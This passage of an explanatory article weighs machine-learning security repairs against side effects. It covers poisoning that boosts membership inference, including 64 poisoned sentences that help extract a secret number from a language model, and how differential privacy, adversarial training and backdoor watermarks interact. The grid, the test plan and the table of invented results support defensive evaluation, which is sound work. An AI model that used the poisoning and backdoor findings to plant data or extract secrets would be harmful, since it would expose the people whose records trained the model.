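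Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplies half of the training data and gives every image in that half the same label. This raised the share of the other party's images that the attacker could identify as training data from 9% to 16%. Cryptography that lets two hospitals train a model together without showing each other their images wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker follows the protocol and only supplies bad data. In a language model, 64 poisoned sentences reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

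The attackers in these experiments did not try to hide the poisoned data, so a check for duplicates or wrong labels might catch it. But a membership test on a model trained only on clean data is a poor measure of what a malicious contributor could learn.

### What differential privacy does to other risks

Differential privacy protects against this combined attack. It limits how much including the target record can change the results of training, even when the rest of the data contains poison. Adding more poisoned copies therefore doesn't raise the limit on the share of members an attacker can identify.

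The guarantee is much weaker against a backdoor, because it has to cover all the poisoned records together. With ε = 2 and eight records, the group's ε is 16, which rules out very little. Limiting each record's gradient might still help in practice. Duddu and colleagues report that early studies found this benefit, while later work attributed it to the choice of training settings.

There is evidence that differentially private training can bring the decision boundary closer to the training records, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. This training can also mask gradients, so a company that adds differential privacy should rerun both PGD and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. However, one study found that some settings for differentially private training produce robust models.

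Accuracy on rare groups usually falls. Suppose a training batch contains 1,000 images of a common condition and 10 of a rare one, and the procedure limits each image's gradient to length 1. The combined gradient has length at most 1,000 for the common images and 10 for the rare ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 is 0.5% of the first maximum and 50% of the second. Lowering ε requires more noise, which widens the accuracy gap between common and rare groups.

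*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) questions whether such trade-offs are justified, since membership attacks do barely better than guessing on large models trained on comprehensive data. This objection is reasonable if outsiders can only query the model, but much weaker if they can also contribute training data.

### Predicting side effects

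Duddu and colleagues tried to explain these interactions by overfitting and memorisation. They measure overfitting as the gap between training and test accuracy. The memorisation of a record (x, y) is

P(correct on x | trained with the record) − P(correct on x | trained without it)

If a model gives a mislabelled X-ray its recorded label 95% of the time when trained on that X-ray and 10% of the time when trained without it, the X-ray's memorisation score is the difference, 0.85.

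They list factors linked to overfitting or memorisation, such as the size of the model and how differently it treats training records and new ones. They predict that a defence raises a risk if it raises a factor that increases that risk, and reduces the risk if it lowers such a factor or raises one that decreases the risk.

The factors often give conflicting predictions. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. Four predict a lower risk and two predict the higher risk that Song and colleagues measured, so a simple majority vote would have been wrong. Duddu and colleagues reach the right answer by giving priority to the difference between training records and new ones, which membership attacks exploit directly. That choice is sensible but takes expert judgement.

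They report that their method agrees with published results in most cases, but they drew its factors from much of the same literature, which weakens this evidence. The method has too few factors to predict some effects, including how adversarial training and differential privacy affect poisoning.

Duddu and colleagues tested two new predictions on census data. They first predicted that training a model to treat demographic groups alike would make its inputs harder to reconstruct. With ten input features, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but with 20 or 30 features it barely changed, as they had expected. They also predicted that explanations of a model's answers would reveal the proportion of women in its training data. An attacker using only the explanations usually did better than guessing, though the experiment didn't show whether the explanations revealed more than the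 answers alone. Both predictions held, but the researchers had picked them partly because they were easy to test.

Experiments by Torp and colleagues suggest that memorisation is a poor predictor of how well model inversion works. A network that had memorised random labels for 99.6% of its training images gave very poor reconstructions. Another network was trained on faces with more than 97% of the pixels removed, yet a classifier recognised 59% of its reconstructions. However, inversion searches for a typical face for each label, and a random label has no typical face. These results therefore don't contradict the evidence that memorisation drives the extraction of actual training records.

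### A grid of repairs against risks

Since predictions are unreliable, a developer has to measure side effects. The grid below can help them decide where to look first. Entries in ordinary type are based on published experiments or proofs, entries in italics are only predictions, and a question mark means neither is available here.

| Repair | Adversarial examples | Poisoning | Membership inference | Reconstruction | Copying | Errors on rare groups |
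|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower | Mixed | Higher | Mixed | Higher | Higher |
| Differential privacy | Mixed | Mixed | Lower | Lower | ? | Higher |
| Removing outliers from the data | Lower | Lower | Higher | *Higher* | ? | Higher |
| More training data | Lower | Little change for backdoors | Lower | ? | ? | ? |
| Backdoor watermark | ? | Must remain possible | *Higher* | *Higher* | Easier to prove | *Higher* |

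Removing outliers can raise the membership risk because the retrained model memorises other records, which then become the most exposed. More training data is the only repair in the grid with no known harm, although three of its cells are empty. Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers, so even a cell in ordinary type may be wrong for a particular model.

One repair can also undo another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) predicts a conflict when an earlier defence relies on a weakness that a later one removes. For example, a company that plants a backdoor as a watermark and then removes backdoors from the model may lose its watermark.

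To make its own grid, the X-ray company would:

1. run every test on the present model and set a limit for each result;
2. make one repair at a time and retrain with several random seeds;
3. rerun every test, adapting each attack to the repaired model;
4. test any combinations of attacks that the threat model allows, such as membership inference after poisoning;
5. test promising repairs together and compare the versions with the limits.

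*Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) provides software for much of this work, including PGD for robustness, LiRA for membership inference and backdoor attacks for poisoning. A tester would still have to add adaptive attacks.

These invented numbers show what the company's results might look like. The middle columns give the share of members correctly identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

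| Version | Robust accuracy | Members caught | Members caught after poisoning | Accuracy on rare conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 64% | 3% | 40% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 9% | 55% | 68% |
| Adversarial training, stopped earlier | 81% | 5% | 50% | 69% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 58% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 60% |

If the company trusts the hospitals that supply its images and worries mainly about dishonest clinics, it should probably choose the third version, which meets the 80% threshold for robust accuracy and leaks less than the second. If any hospital can contribute images and being in the data reveals a serious diagnosis, only the private version protects privacy well enough, but it fails the robustness test. The company could then rely on insurers' checks to catch fraud, but it would also have to decide whether a model that misses 40% of rare conditions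 is safe to sell.
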